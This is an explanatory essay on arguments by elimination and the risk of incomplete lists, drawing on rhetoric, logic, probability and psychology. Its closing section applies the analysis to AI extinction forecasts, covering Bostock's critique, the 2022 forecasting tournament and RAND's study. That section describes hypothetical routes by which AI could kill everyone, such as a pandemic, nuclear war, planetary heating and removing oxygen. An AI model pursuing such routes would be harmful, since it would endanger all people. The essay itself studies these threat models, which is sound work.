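# Argument by Elimination and the Problem of Unlisted Options

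## What is an argument by elimination, and how does it differ from a false dilemma?

An argument by elimination lists the possibilities, refutes all but one, and concludes that the remaining one is true. In another form, it refutes them all and concludes that the claim they would have supported is false. Doctors use it to reach a diagnosis, and mathematicians use it to finish a proof. Its weakness is that refuting the listed possibilities can lead to a false conclusion if the true one is not on the list.

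The Roman rhetoric teacher Quintilian illustrated both forms with court cases in his first-century handbook *Institutio Oratoria* (English translation by Harold Edgeworth Butler, 1920–1922). In one, a man says that he lent somebody money. His opponent replies that the man must have already had the money, received it from another person, found it or stolen it, and that since he did none of these, he never made the loan. In the other, a man claims to own a slave. Either the slave was born in the man's house, or the man bought him, received him as a gift, inherited him or captured him in war, or the slave belongs to somebody else. The advocate rules out every option but the last and concludes that the slave belongs to somebody else.

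The two cases differ in what both sides accept at the start. Both sides agree that the slave came from somewhere, so one entry on the list has to be true, and it must be the one left after the others are ruled out. In the loan case, the two sides disagree about whether the loan was made at all. The list covers the ways the lender could have got the money if he had made the loan, so ruling them all out also rules out the loan.

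Later in *Institutio Oratoria*, Quintilian describes using the method in court himself. He would lay out all the facts of a case and then dispose of every one except the fact he wanted the judge to believe. But he warned his pupils that if the speaker leaves out a single alternative, "our whole case will fail", and the audience will laugh. His own slave example leaves out an alternative. Roman law allowed a master whose slave had injured someone to hand the slave over to the victim instead of paying damages. A claimant who had acquired a slave that way would fail all five tests of ownership on the list and still be the owner.

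Quintilian thought it safer to copy a question Cicero asked in a speech for his client Caecina. Butler loosely translates it as "If this is not the point at issue, what is?" The Latin in *Institutio Oratoria* is *Si haec actio non sit, quae sit?*, and an *actio* is a legal action, so Cicero was asking which lawsuit would fit the case if this one did not.

Armed men had kept Caecina off an estate, and he sought a magistrate's injunction as a remedy. The other side replied that the injunction dealt with ejection, and that nobody can eject a man from a place he never entered. In the speech, available in English on the website Attalus, Cicero asks the opposing counsel to imagine armed men barring him from his own house. He then asks whether the counsel would use the same procedure as Caecina, a different one, or none. These are the only possible answers. Answering "none" would be absurd in so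 serious a matter, and answering "the same" would concede the case. That leaves "a different one", and Cicero invites his opponent to name it.

Lucius Calpurnius had already named one, an action for assault, and Cicero had to answer it on its merits by arguing that winning such an action would punish the attacker without giving the victim his property back. So the question is safer than a list, because the opponent has to find whatever the speaker missed. It isn't perfectly safe, because there may be an option the opponent can't think of either.

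### Names, and a different method with the same name

Quintilian put the argument in a class he called *ex remotione*, "from removal", which Butler translated as "argument by elimination". The *Rhetorica ad Herennium*, a Latin handbook of the first century BC that readers long credited to Cicero, calls it *expeditio* (Silva Rhetoricae, "Rhetorica ad Herennium"). In the same online guide, under *expeditio*, Burton remarks that the handbook lists it as a figure of speech, though it is really a method of argument. Burton's example is a bomb that the accused must have made, bought or stolen. He lacks the wits to make one and the money to buy one, so he stole it.

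Burton adds that the argument is sometimes called the "method of residues" when a speaker uses it in refutation. The label can be confusing because John Stuart Mill used it in *A System of Logic* (1843) for a way of finding causes by subtraction. An investigator takes a phenomenon, subtracts the part that known causes explain, and attributes the rest to the remaining causes. Astronomers found Neptune this way in 1846. They subtracted the pull of the known planets from the motion of Uranus and traced the remaining discrepancy to a planet nobody had yet identified, without listing rival hypotheses and refuting them one by one.

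Mill's method can go wrong too. Astronomers found a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and some attributed it to another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan and spent decades looking for. Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein showed in 1915 that Newton's theory of gravity was slightly wrong, so the astronomers had subtracted too little for the effects of the causes they already knew.

### The logic

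In modern logic, elimination is a disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". Heck (2011), replying to a reader who had looked for "the process of elimination" in logic textbooks without success, explained that it was there under another name and that the rule extends to any number of options:

- A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ
- not A₁, not A₂, …, not Aₙ₋₁
- therefore Aₙ

The slave argument has this shape, with six options. The loan argument begins from a conditional, where C is the claim under attack:

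- if C, then A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ
- not A₁, not A₂, …, not Aₙ
- therefore not C

It is easy to turn the loan pattern into the slave pattern by adding "or not C" to the end of the list. Cicero does this with a murder defence in *De Inventione*, an early work that Fortenbaugh (1996), in *Cicero, On Invention 1.51-77*, dates to between about 90 and 80 BC. The argument is that the defendant killed from enmity, from fear, from hope of gain or to please a friend, or else he did not kill at all, since nobody commits a great crime without a motive. He had none of the four motives, so he did not kill.

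Cicero called argument by elimination "enumeration" and classed it among the irrefutable kinds of proof. Quintilian, well over a century later, called it risky. Cicero was right that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but Quintilian was right to worry about the premises, because the list of options may be incomplete. For example, a man who kills the wrong person in the dark has a motive that isn't among Cicero's four, since he has no quarrel with the victim and nothing to gain from the death.

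Heck also gives a version for finding the thing that fits a description: anything that is F is a, b or c; a and b are not F; therefore c is F. This needs one more premise, that something is F. Suppose a detective is sure that if anyone poisoned the old man, it was the butler, the cook or the nephew. Clearing the butler and the cook doesn't show that the nephew did it, because the old man may have died of a bad heart. If the detective then clears the nephew too, she can't tell by logic alone whether nobody poisoned the old man or the list was missing someone.

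The form is valid however many options are listed, so whether an argument by elimination is sound depends on its premises. A longer list requires more refutations, any of which could be wrong. Suppose ten options are mutually exclusive, and nine of them each still have a 5 percent chance of being true after the arguer has done his best to refute them. Those nine have a combined probability of 45 percent, so the remaining option has a probability of at most 55 percent. The arguer can check the refutations one at a time, but the premise that the list is exhaustive is harder to check because it concerns everything that isn't on the list.

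### Grounds for calling a list exhaustive

Sometimes the form of the list guarantees that it is complete, as when it consists of a claim and its denial. In another of Quintilian's examples, a citizen was either born one or made one, which amounts to asking whether he was a citizen from birth. Cicero's "the same procedure, a different one or none" combines two yes-or-no questions, whether there is a procedure and whether it is this one. However, one side of such a split tends to be very broad. To refute "a different procedure", Cicero would have had to refute every other procedure in Roman law, which is why he asked his opponent to pick one.

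Two options don't always cover every possibility the way a yes-or-no split does. Quintilian quotes Cicero's defence of Cluentius, which centred on bribery at an earlier trial. Cicero reasoned that if someone bribed that court, it was either Cluentius or his enemy Oppianicus, so ruling out one would prove it was the other. But a third person could have paid the bribe. Logic didn't exclude that possibility, so Cicero relied on a concession, saying that not even the worst enemy of Cluentius would refuse to grant him the premise.

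Mathematicians can go further and prove that a list of cases is complete. Any whole number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 on division by 3. Squaring numbers of these three kinds gives remainders of 0, 1 and 1, so no square ever leaves a remainder of 2. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used the same strategy on a much larger scale to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They proved that this map would have to contain at least one pattern from a long list, then used a computer to show that none of the patterns can occur in it, so no such map exists. The proof has the same form as the loan argument, and a later version by Neil Robertson and colleagues uses 633 patterns.

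Outside mathematics, a rule or a barrier can guarantee that a list of options is complete. A multiple-choice question has four answers, and the examiner has promised that one of them is correct. Election rules can limit voters to the names on the ballot. The guarantee is only as reliable as the rule or barrier behind it. A passenger list, for example, is incomplete if there is a stowaway on board.

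Most everyday lists rest on weaker grounds, namely that somebody looked for further options and found none. *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism* (Tomić, 2021) gives an example. A patient's symptoms point to COVID-19 or seasonal influenza, the laboratory rules out COVID-19, and so it is influenza. This inference is reasonable in a bad flu season, but many other viruses cause a fever and a cough.

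Conces and Walters (2023), in *Something Called the 'False Dilemma Fallacy' (FDF)*, discuss the argument that Sweden and Finland could either stay vulnerable to Russia or join NATO, that they could not stay vulnerable, and that joining was therefore the only option left. They add a third option, in which the two countries rewrite their bilateral defence plan so that an attack on one counts as an attack on the other. They decline to call even this longer list exhaustive, since neither of them is a security expert: "Our combined powers of imagination might not have been up to the task."

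A yes-or-no split, a proof or a properly closed inventory can guarantee that no option is missing from the list. A search can only make this likely, and how likely depends on who searched, how hard and where. After a search, some probability should therefore stay with a catch-all option, "something else".

### Disjunctive arguments

A disjunctive argument is easy to confuse with an argument by elimination because both consist of a list. A disjunctive argument concludes that a result is likely because any one of several routes would bring it about. One good route is enough, so the list need not be complete.

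Suppose the head of security at a bank thinks thieves will probably get in this year, because they could tunnel in, bribe a guard or hack the alarm software. If each route has a 20 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If she overlooked a fourth route with the same independent chance of working, the true figure is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent, so she understated her own conclusion by leaving it out.

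A colleague disagrees, and he argues by elimination. He shows that the tunnel, the bribe and the software attack are all impossible, and concludes that nobody will get in. His argument fails because it omits the fourth route, so he puts the chance of burglary at zero when it is 20 percent.

The same omission therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of argument. This also matters for how people answer disjunctive arguments. Refuting every route she listed removes her reasons for expecting a burglary. But to conclude that there will be no burglary, the colleague needs the premise that there are no other routes, which her argument never needed. Her argument can go wrong in other ways. For example, if all her routes require getting past the same outer gate, they are not independent and may all fail together.

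### False dilemmas

People who object to an incomplete list of options usually call it a "false dilemma" or a "false dichotomy," and textbooks often treat the two terms as names for the same mistake. Tomić distinguishes them. A false dichotomy is an "either–or" statement that wrongly presents its options as the only ones. A false dilemma and a false disjunctive syllogism are arguments with an "either–or" premise, which plays a different role in each.

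| | Schema | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False dichotomy (a statement) | A or B | Either the physician prescribes pills or the symptoms remain. |
| False disjunctive syllogism (an argument) | A or B; not B; therefore A | Either the physician prescribes pills or the symptoms remain. They will not remain. So the physician should prescribe pills. |
| False dilemma (an argument) | A or B; if A then C; if B then C; therefore C | Either you talk to your boss about his unfair treatment of a colleague or you avoid the subject. If you talk, he will resent it and carry on. If you don't, nobody will have challenged him and he will carry on. So he will carry on. |

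A disjunctive syllogism rules options out, while in a dilemma every option stays and each leads to the same consequence. (In a variant, the consequences differ, as when either the boss turns on you as well or your friend stops trusting you.) A dilemma's list of options can be complete. Quintilian gives a stock Roman example about evidence under torture: a man who can bear pain will lie, and so will a man who can't. Every man either can or can't bear pain, so a critic has to attack the claims about what each man would do.

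An incomplete list is one way for a disjunctive syllogism to go wrong. Tomić describes another, "affirming a disjunct", where someone argues from "A or B" and "B" to "not A" although both could be true. Cicero's speech for Cluentius risks this error, because proof that Oppianicus paid the bribes clears Cluentius only if they did not both pay.

An incomplete list of options leaves an argument by elimination valid but can make it unsound. An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose regular exercise would cure the patient. Then the conclusion that the physician must prescribe pills is false. The premise "either the physician prescribes pills or the symptoms remain" is also false, so the argument is unsound even though its conclusion follows from its premises.

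Conces and Walters rightly point out that a missing option does not by itself make "A or B" false, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true or B is true. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, so the surviving option came true even though the list of two was incomplete. A gap always leaves the arguer without enough reason to believe the premise, and it makes the premise false when the missing option is true and the listed options are not.

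Conces and Walters conclude from this that the fallacy is formal, a defect in the structure of the argument. They say that once the missing option is written into the premise, the real argument is "A or B or C; not A; therefore B", which is invalid. Tomić (2024), in *Is False Dilemma Really a Formal Fallacy?*, replies that this is a different argument from the one the speaker gave, and that the same treatment would make any argument invalid. For example, "if it rains or snows, the match is off; it will rain or snow; so the match is off" is valid, but the conclusion no longer follows if "or be windy" is added to the second premise. Tomić has the stronger case, because an argument's validity depends on the premises it actually has.

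A critic who suspects that the list leaves out an option can respond in two ways, which Tomić calls tenability criticism and active criticism. In tenability criticism, the critic asks why we should believe that any of the listed options is true. The critic doesn't have to suggest another option, and the criticism is fair whenever the arguer has given no reason to think the list is complete. But the arguer can reply, as Cicero did, by asking what else there could be.

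In active criticism, the critic names the missing option. Tomić counters the argument for pills by suggesting exercise, a course in some skill the patient always wanted to learn, or coaching to reduce everyday stress. Naming an option is usually the more powerful reply, though the arguer may refute the new option, add it to the list and continue the argument.

A new option rebuts a dilemma only if it also avoids the consequence that the listed options share. Going to the human resources department works as a reply to the dilemma about the boss because he would presumably stop once he learned that people in charge knew what he was doing. Tomić gives a contrasting case in which either of two psychological programmes would improve a person's well-being. Exercise is a third option, but it would improve well-being too, so the conclusion stands. In an argument by elimination, any new option that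 the arguer cannot refute is enough to block the inference to the remaining option.

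## Why do options go missing, and how much should they count?

How much a missing option matters depends on the probability of the catch-all, "something else", which rises as the arguer refutes the other options. Suppose a factory pump has stopped. The engineer gives a blocked intake a probability of 0.30, a blown fuse 0.30, a worn seal 0.25 and a snapped belt 0.10, which leaves 0.05 for the catch-all. She checks the intake, the fuse and the seal, and finds nothing wrong.

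To update by Bayes' rule, she multiplies each cause's prior probability by the probability of getting these results if that cause were true, then divides each product by the sum of the products. A blocked intake would not have looked clear, so it gets 0.30 × 0 = 0, and the fuse and the seal likewise get 0. The belt gets 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 and the catch-all gets 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which add up to 0.15.

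- belt: 0.10 / 0.15 ≈ 0.67
- something else: 0.05 / 0.15 ≈ 0.33

The belt is still twice as likely as something else, as it was at the start. But the catch-all has gone from one chance in twenty to one in three, so she should look at the belt before she orders a new one. (The calculation assumes that the pump has only one fault and that her checks are reliable.)

Quintilian's loan argument refutes every option in order to refute a claim. The important quantity here is coverage, the probability that the claim, if true, is true by one of the listed routes. Suppose an auditor gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a cashier has been stealing. She lists ways he could have done it and rules them all out. She was certain to get this result if he is honest, but if he has been stealing, she gets it only when he used a method she didn't list, which has a probability of one minus the coverage.

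- coverage of 80 percent: (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.04 / 0.84 ≈ 0.05
- coverage of 30 percent: (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.14 / 0.94 ≈ 0.15

For a prior probability p and coverage c, the general formula is p(1 − c) / (1 − pc). It gives zero only when coverage is 100 percent. If coverage is 30 percent, the auditor can refute every route on her list without error and still learn very little about the cashier.

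People who plan searches for lost hikers and hunters use the same formula. Hill (2012) explains in *Cognition in the woods* that they divide the map into segments, give each one a probability, and reserve some for the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. Instead of coverage, they use the "probability of detection", the chance that the searchers would have found the person if he had been in the segment. Since nobody searches the rest of the world, its probability rises each time a team returns without finding him.

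A planner who starts with too low a probability that the hunter is outside the search area will be slow to look elsewhere. Suppose teams cover the whole area, with an 80 percent chance of finding him if he is there, and don't find him. A planner who began with a 5 percent probability that he was outside should now raise it to 21 percent, while one who began with 20 percent should raise it to 56 percent. According to Hill, the most common reason for a long delay in finding a lost person is that he had left the search area and the planners had not extended it soon enough.

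### Why people overlook missing options

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they published in 1978 on how people treat a catch-all category. They used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure (here, a car that won't start) to its possible causes. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

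One group of students saw the full tree and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two other groups saw pruned trees, each missing three of the named branches. The researchers told every group that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities. If the students had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share to "all other problems". The researchers also ran the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

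| Group and branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | "Other" with full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches that remained. When the tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, for example, their average for the battery rose from 26 to 43 percent. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

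Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The mechanics did a little better than that description suggests, moving about 41 percent of the missing share to the catch-all, compared with 16 and 28 percent for the two groups of students. However, only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the pruned one.

The last column of the table comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend on which causes they see listed, but it doesn't show the true share of "other" causes.

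Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the catch-all branch of a fault tree. The first is availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a heading like "all other problems" brings few to mind. The second is ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to. Someone who thinks of a corroded cable, for example, may count it under "battery". The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, and a low estimate for the catch-all would then be sensible. Russo and Kolzow found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity added to it, but they could trace none of the error to credibility.

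People may underestimate unlisted causes because those causes don't come to mind, but evidence is mixed on whether making people think of more causes helps. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found that it reduced the error among managers. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) describes an experiment in which people who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to produce fewer. They found the longer task harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare.

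Further experiments in the same paper suggest that this depends on expertise. People who knew little about the subject relied on how easily reasons came to mind, while people who knew more relied on the content of the reasons. People who knew more were also less biased by a pruned tree, although they still didn't adjust fully. So asking for more options is probably better advice for an expert than for a beginner.

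### Unpacking

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

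s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description (splitting it into named parts) tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes those cases more vivid. Suppose someone's support is 1 for "all other problems" and 9 for the named branches combined. He will give the catch-all a probability of 1/10, or 10 percent. If a friend then mentions the starter, the ignition and vandals, and his support for the catch-all rises to 4, he will give it 4/13, or about 31 percent.

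The theory also predicts that the probabilities people give the parts will often add up to more than the probability they give the whole. In one study that Hill cites, physicians estimated the chances of the various outcomes for a hypothetical heart patient, and their estimates added up to 164 percent on average.

Hill tested the theory on 32 men with experience of search planning, using a fictional deer hunter lost in the woods of Nova Scotia. Half estimated the probability that he was in each of five segments of the search area. The other half considered five ways he could have left it. Afterwards, the first group lowered their average estimate of the probability that he was outside the search area from 16 to 14 percent, while the second group raised theirs from 19 to 22 percent.

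These are small changes, and only 11 of the 32 men gave a higher probability to the possibility they had unpacked. The totals differed much more. The men first gave the whole of the rest of the world 19 percent, but a few minutes later they gave the five exits a total of 72 percent. The case was invented, so we can't know which figure was closer to the truth.

Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Hill mentions Tversky and Koehler's finding that people give a higher probability to dying of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to dying of any natural cause, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, report that in earlier work people gave the unpacked description a lower probability when the named causes were asthma and the flu.

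In their own experiment, 162 first-year students read descriptions such as that of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the probability that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others estimated the probability that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three phrasings describe the same possibility. Across all the descriptions, students' estimates averaged 56 percent when the question included no example, 57 percent when it included a typical one like tarantulas, and 45 percent when it included an untypical one like horses.

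Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average the support for the named cases when they should add it. If so, one far-fetched example could make the whole catch-all seem less likely, so a critic who wants an audience to take it seriously should choose examples carefully.

A long list can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a writer describes 100 independent routes to a disaster, and readers give each one a probability of 1 percent because they are unwilling to go lower. Their estimate of the chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the true probability of each route is 1 in 10,000, the correct answer is about 1 percent. The writer could raise the readers' estimate further by splitting each route in two, without finding any new danger.

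Some evidence suggests that people do have such a floor. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the probability that three spinners would all land on black, with correct answers as low as 0.002. Many gave the combination a higher probability than its least likely part, which is impossible. Those who avoided that mistake still tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities. Fischhoff suggests that people may give "some too-high epsilon", a small number that is still too large, to anything they consider possible.

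A short list tends to make the catch-all look too small, and a long list of remote possibilities can make their total probability look too big. As a compromise, Hill proposes that half of a search team's planners unpack the search area and half unpack the rest of the world. The team would then average estimates with opposite biases, though nobody had tested whether the result would be more accurate.

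### The best of a bad lot

A version of the same problem arises in science. Scientists often can't refute every rival to a theory, so they choose the theory that explains the evidence best, a method known as inference to the best explanation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that the chosen theory may be only the best of a bad lot. Scientists can compare only the theories somebody has thought of, and they may have no reason to believe the true one is among them.

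In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén adapts an example from van Fraassen. A man hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and his cheese disappears. He thinks of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but he would be foolish to believe it, because he has forgotten that mice could be the cause.

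Dellsén applies the point to elimination too. If a source has proposed ten hypotheses and scientists have refuted nine, anyone who concludes that the tenth is true is trusting a source whose other proposals have all failed. The engineer with the pump treated the belt as twice as likely as the catch-all throughout her calculation, but her three wrong guesses might also be a sign that she doesn't understand the pump very well. In that case, the catch-all deserves a probability higher than 0.33.

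An arguer could try to avoid the problem by comparing a hypothesis with its denial, since one of the two must be true. Peter Lipton, a prominent defender of inference to the best explanation, considered this move. Dellsén replies that a denial usually explains nothing. The hypothesis that somebody burgled a flat explains the broken lock, the overturned furniture and the missing valuables, while the hypothesis that nobody burgled it explains none of them. The burglary hypothesis therefore wins automatically, as any explanation would against its own denial.

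A catch-all causes the same trouble for Bayes' rule. Suppose the pump made a grinding noise before it stopped. The engineer can estimate how likely the noise would be with a worn seal, but can't easily do the same for "something else".

Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, argues that the objection depends on the claim that the truth is always more likely to be among the explanations nobody has considered. But van Fraassen doesn't need such a strong claim. If scientists have no idea whether the truth is on their list, they already lack a good reason to believe the best explanation on it.

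A better reply is to say when the inference is safe. In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) allows it only when the arguer has good reason to believe two things. The first is that the hypothesis is the best of all the easily available explanations, including those he could find by thinking calmly or asking an expert. The second is that it would still be the best if inquiry continued freely.

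The first condition is needed for cases like that of a man who finds a mess in the kitchen and blames the flatmate he is angry with, when a moment's thought would have reminded him of the other flatmate. For the second, Davey imagines somebody looking for Bigfoot in a little-known forest. The searcher looks by day and night, in different seasons and with hidden cameras, and finds nothing. The best available explanation is that there is no Bigfoot in the forest. But the forest keeps surprising him, and for all he knows it contains animals that can flee faster than any he has seen. He can't tell whether further exploration would overturn his explanation, so he isn't yet entitled to believe it.

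This is a good answer to van Fraassen, since neither the angry flatmate nor the man who forgot about mice meets the conditions. But the arguer still has to judge what future inquiry will find, and even a well-founded judgment can be wrong. Davey gives Newton's law of gravitation as an example of a justified inference. The law's successes made it seem extremely unlikely that any rival could do as well, but Einstein's theory did better. Davey can reply that a justified belief can be false, and that Newton's law remains an excellent approximation.

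### Unconceived alternatives

Van Fraassen had asked what reason scientists have to think that the truth is on their list. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford turned to the history of science. He used cases like Newton's to argue that scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory when their evidence supported another equally well, one that nobody had thought of yet and that later scientists accepted. If so, this has probably happened with some of today's fundamental theories too.

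Stanford's argument implies that the catch-all should have a high initial probability in fundamental science, because of the field's record of overlooked alternatives. The argument is weaker for a stopped pump, because engineers have seen most of the possible faults many times.

One strong reply is that scientists can sometimes rule out alternatives they haven't conceived of. Davey draws on Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. In Mayo's example, a detective who establishes that a killer was under six feet tall rules out everyone six feet or taller without listing them.

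Her scientific example is Jean Perrin's work on Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Perrin wanted to show that nothing outside the liquid caused it. He argued that any outside influence would make the particles move in a coordinated pattern. His experiments would almost certainly have detected such a pattern, but they found only uncoordinated motion. So he could rule out every outside cause, including those nobody had thought of.

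This method works only when all members of a class, known and unknown, would leave the same kind of trace. Perrin needed a reason to believe that every outside influence would coordinate the particles' movements, because his test would have missed any that didn't. The test also couldn't rule out unknown causes inside the liquid.

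## Do arguments that AI will not destroy humanity rest on incomplete lists?

One way to argue that AI will not wipe out humanity is to list the ways it might. A plague would miss people on remote islands, a nuclear war would leave survivors far from the targets, and so on. The arguer concludes that extinction is very unlikely because none of these is likely to kill everyone.

This is Quintilian's loan argument with "unlikely" in place of "false", so it needs high coverage, meaning that if AI did kill everyone, it would very probably do so in one of the listed ways. Suppose someone gives extinction a probability of 10 percent, then correctly refutes every route on her list. By the formula used for the cashier, coverage of 50 percent lowers her probability only to about 5 percent, and she needs coverage of about 91 percent to reach 1 percent. In practice she will have shown only that the routes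 are unlikely, so she must also add back the probability that remains for each one.

### Exhaustive free association

J Bostock (2025), in *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts*, calls this reasoning "exhaustive free association". Someone rules out A, B, C and D, can't think of anything else, and treats the question as settled. "These parts" are the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist communities, which have a strong interest in AI risk.

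Bostock's AI example is about superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. According to Bostock, they listed the main ways AI could kill everyone (pandemic, nuclear war and chemical weapons), decided that none was likely to succeed, and gave a probability that Bostock remembers as less than 1 percent. Bostock says they missed routes such as an AI taking over the entire supply chain and heating the atmosphere to 150°C as a by-product of its industry, which it could do even if it had no goal of killing people.

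Bostock finds the same mistake in ordinary computer security, in estimates by the charity Rethink Priorities of how much welfare different animals are capable of, and in a defence of the "miracle of the sun" at Fátima that rejects a long series of natural explanations.

Bostock grants that argument by elimination often works. Someone who has been to many parties can list what a party needs, and a mathematician can prove that a problem reduces to exactly 523 cases. Bad arguments of this form persuade people partly because they resemble these good ones. They are also hard to answer in a debate, where "there's probably an explanation I can't think of" sounds ridiculous. A well-prepared speaker can let an opponent raise the obvious options and then refute each one, which makes the opponent look foolish without showing that the list was complete.

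Bostock allows the arguer to defend the argument by showing that the list is exhaustive, or by appealing to a reference class (a set of similar past cases), provided one class is clearly the best fit. Bostock thinks it is better still to improve the argument, for example by working from a general principle or stating its assumptions.

### What the forecasters did

The superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Over four stages, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so they also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

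For the extinction question, participants estimated the probability that AI would kill everyone or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. In a survey after the tournament, some participants also estimated the risk assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. In that survey, AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a similar degree.

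| Median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.38% | 3% |
| Those who answered the later survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| Survey answer, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The teams' written summaries give several reasons for low estimates. Some forecasters doubted that current methods would lead to AGI and pointed out that earlier predictions of it had failed. Others expected people to regulate AI, keep it away from critical systems or fight back.

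Many stressed how hard it is to kill everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes have about ten thousand members. Another compared people in remote places to raccoons, saying an AI would have no reason to hunt down either.

This last argument doesn't depend on a list. Its premise is that any method must reach people who are scattered and hard to find, so, like Perrin's argument about Brownian motion, it covers possibilities nobody has thought of. Its weakness is that some methods don't require finding anyone. Bostock's example of an atmosphere at 150°C is a good objection, because that heat would kill people in both the Sahara and the Amazon.

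But the teams had thought of routes like that. One summary describes an AI that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, without concern for living things. Another describes an AI that cools the planet to suit its computers.

A participant in the tournament also disputed the charge in a comment on Bostock's post, saying that most superforecasters never reached the point of listing methods. They tried to imagine how AI could differ enough from normal technology to attempt something like starting a nuclear war, and mostly found no way for it to become powerful enough to make particular methods worth analysing. The participant suggested calling this "Proof by Failure of Imagination".

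Bostock's charge is therefore a poor description of what happened. The summaries record what the teams discussed, not how each person reached a number, so some forecasters may have reasoned from a short list of weapons. But the written record contains other arguments and a longer list.

The participant's account is a weak defence because it describes another failed search, this time for ways AI could become powerful. There is some evidence that the superforecasters' imagination did fall short there. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this result a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average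 probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

These results weaken any low estimate of extinction risk that relies on AI staying weak, but they don't show that the experts' estimate is right. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Doubts about whether AGI will arrive explain only part of the superforecasters' confidence. When they assumed it would arrive by 2070, their median estimate rose about fourfold, but only to 1 percent.

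### RAND's three routes

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, is a clearer case of reasoning from a list. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tested this on three possible routes to extinction, asking whether AI could succeed but not whether it would try.

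The team thought some people would survive a nuclear war even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

**Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not rule out this route.

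Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would heat the whole Earth enough to make it uninhabitable. Ordinary climate change would leave somewhere to live, if only near the poles.

In the report, quoted at length in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team calls the third route "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about. So RAND did not eliminate every route on its list. The team was looking for a counterexample, so a short list was fine. If all three routes had failed, the hypothesis would still have been unproven.

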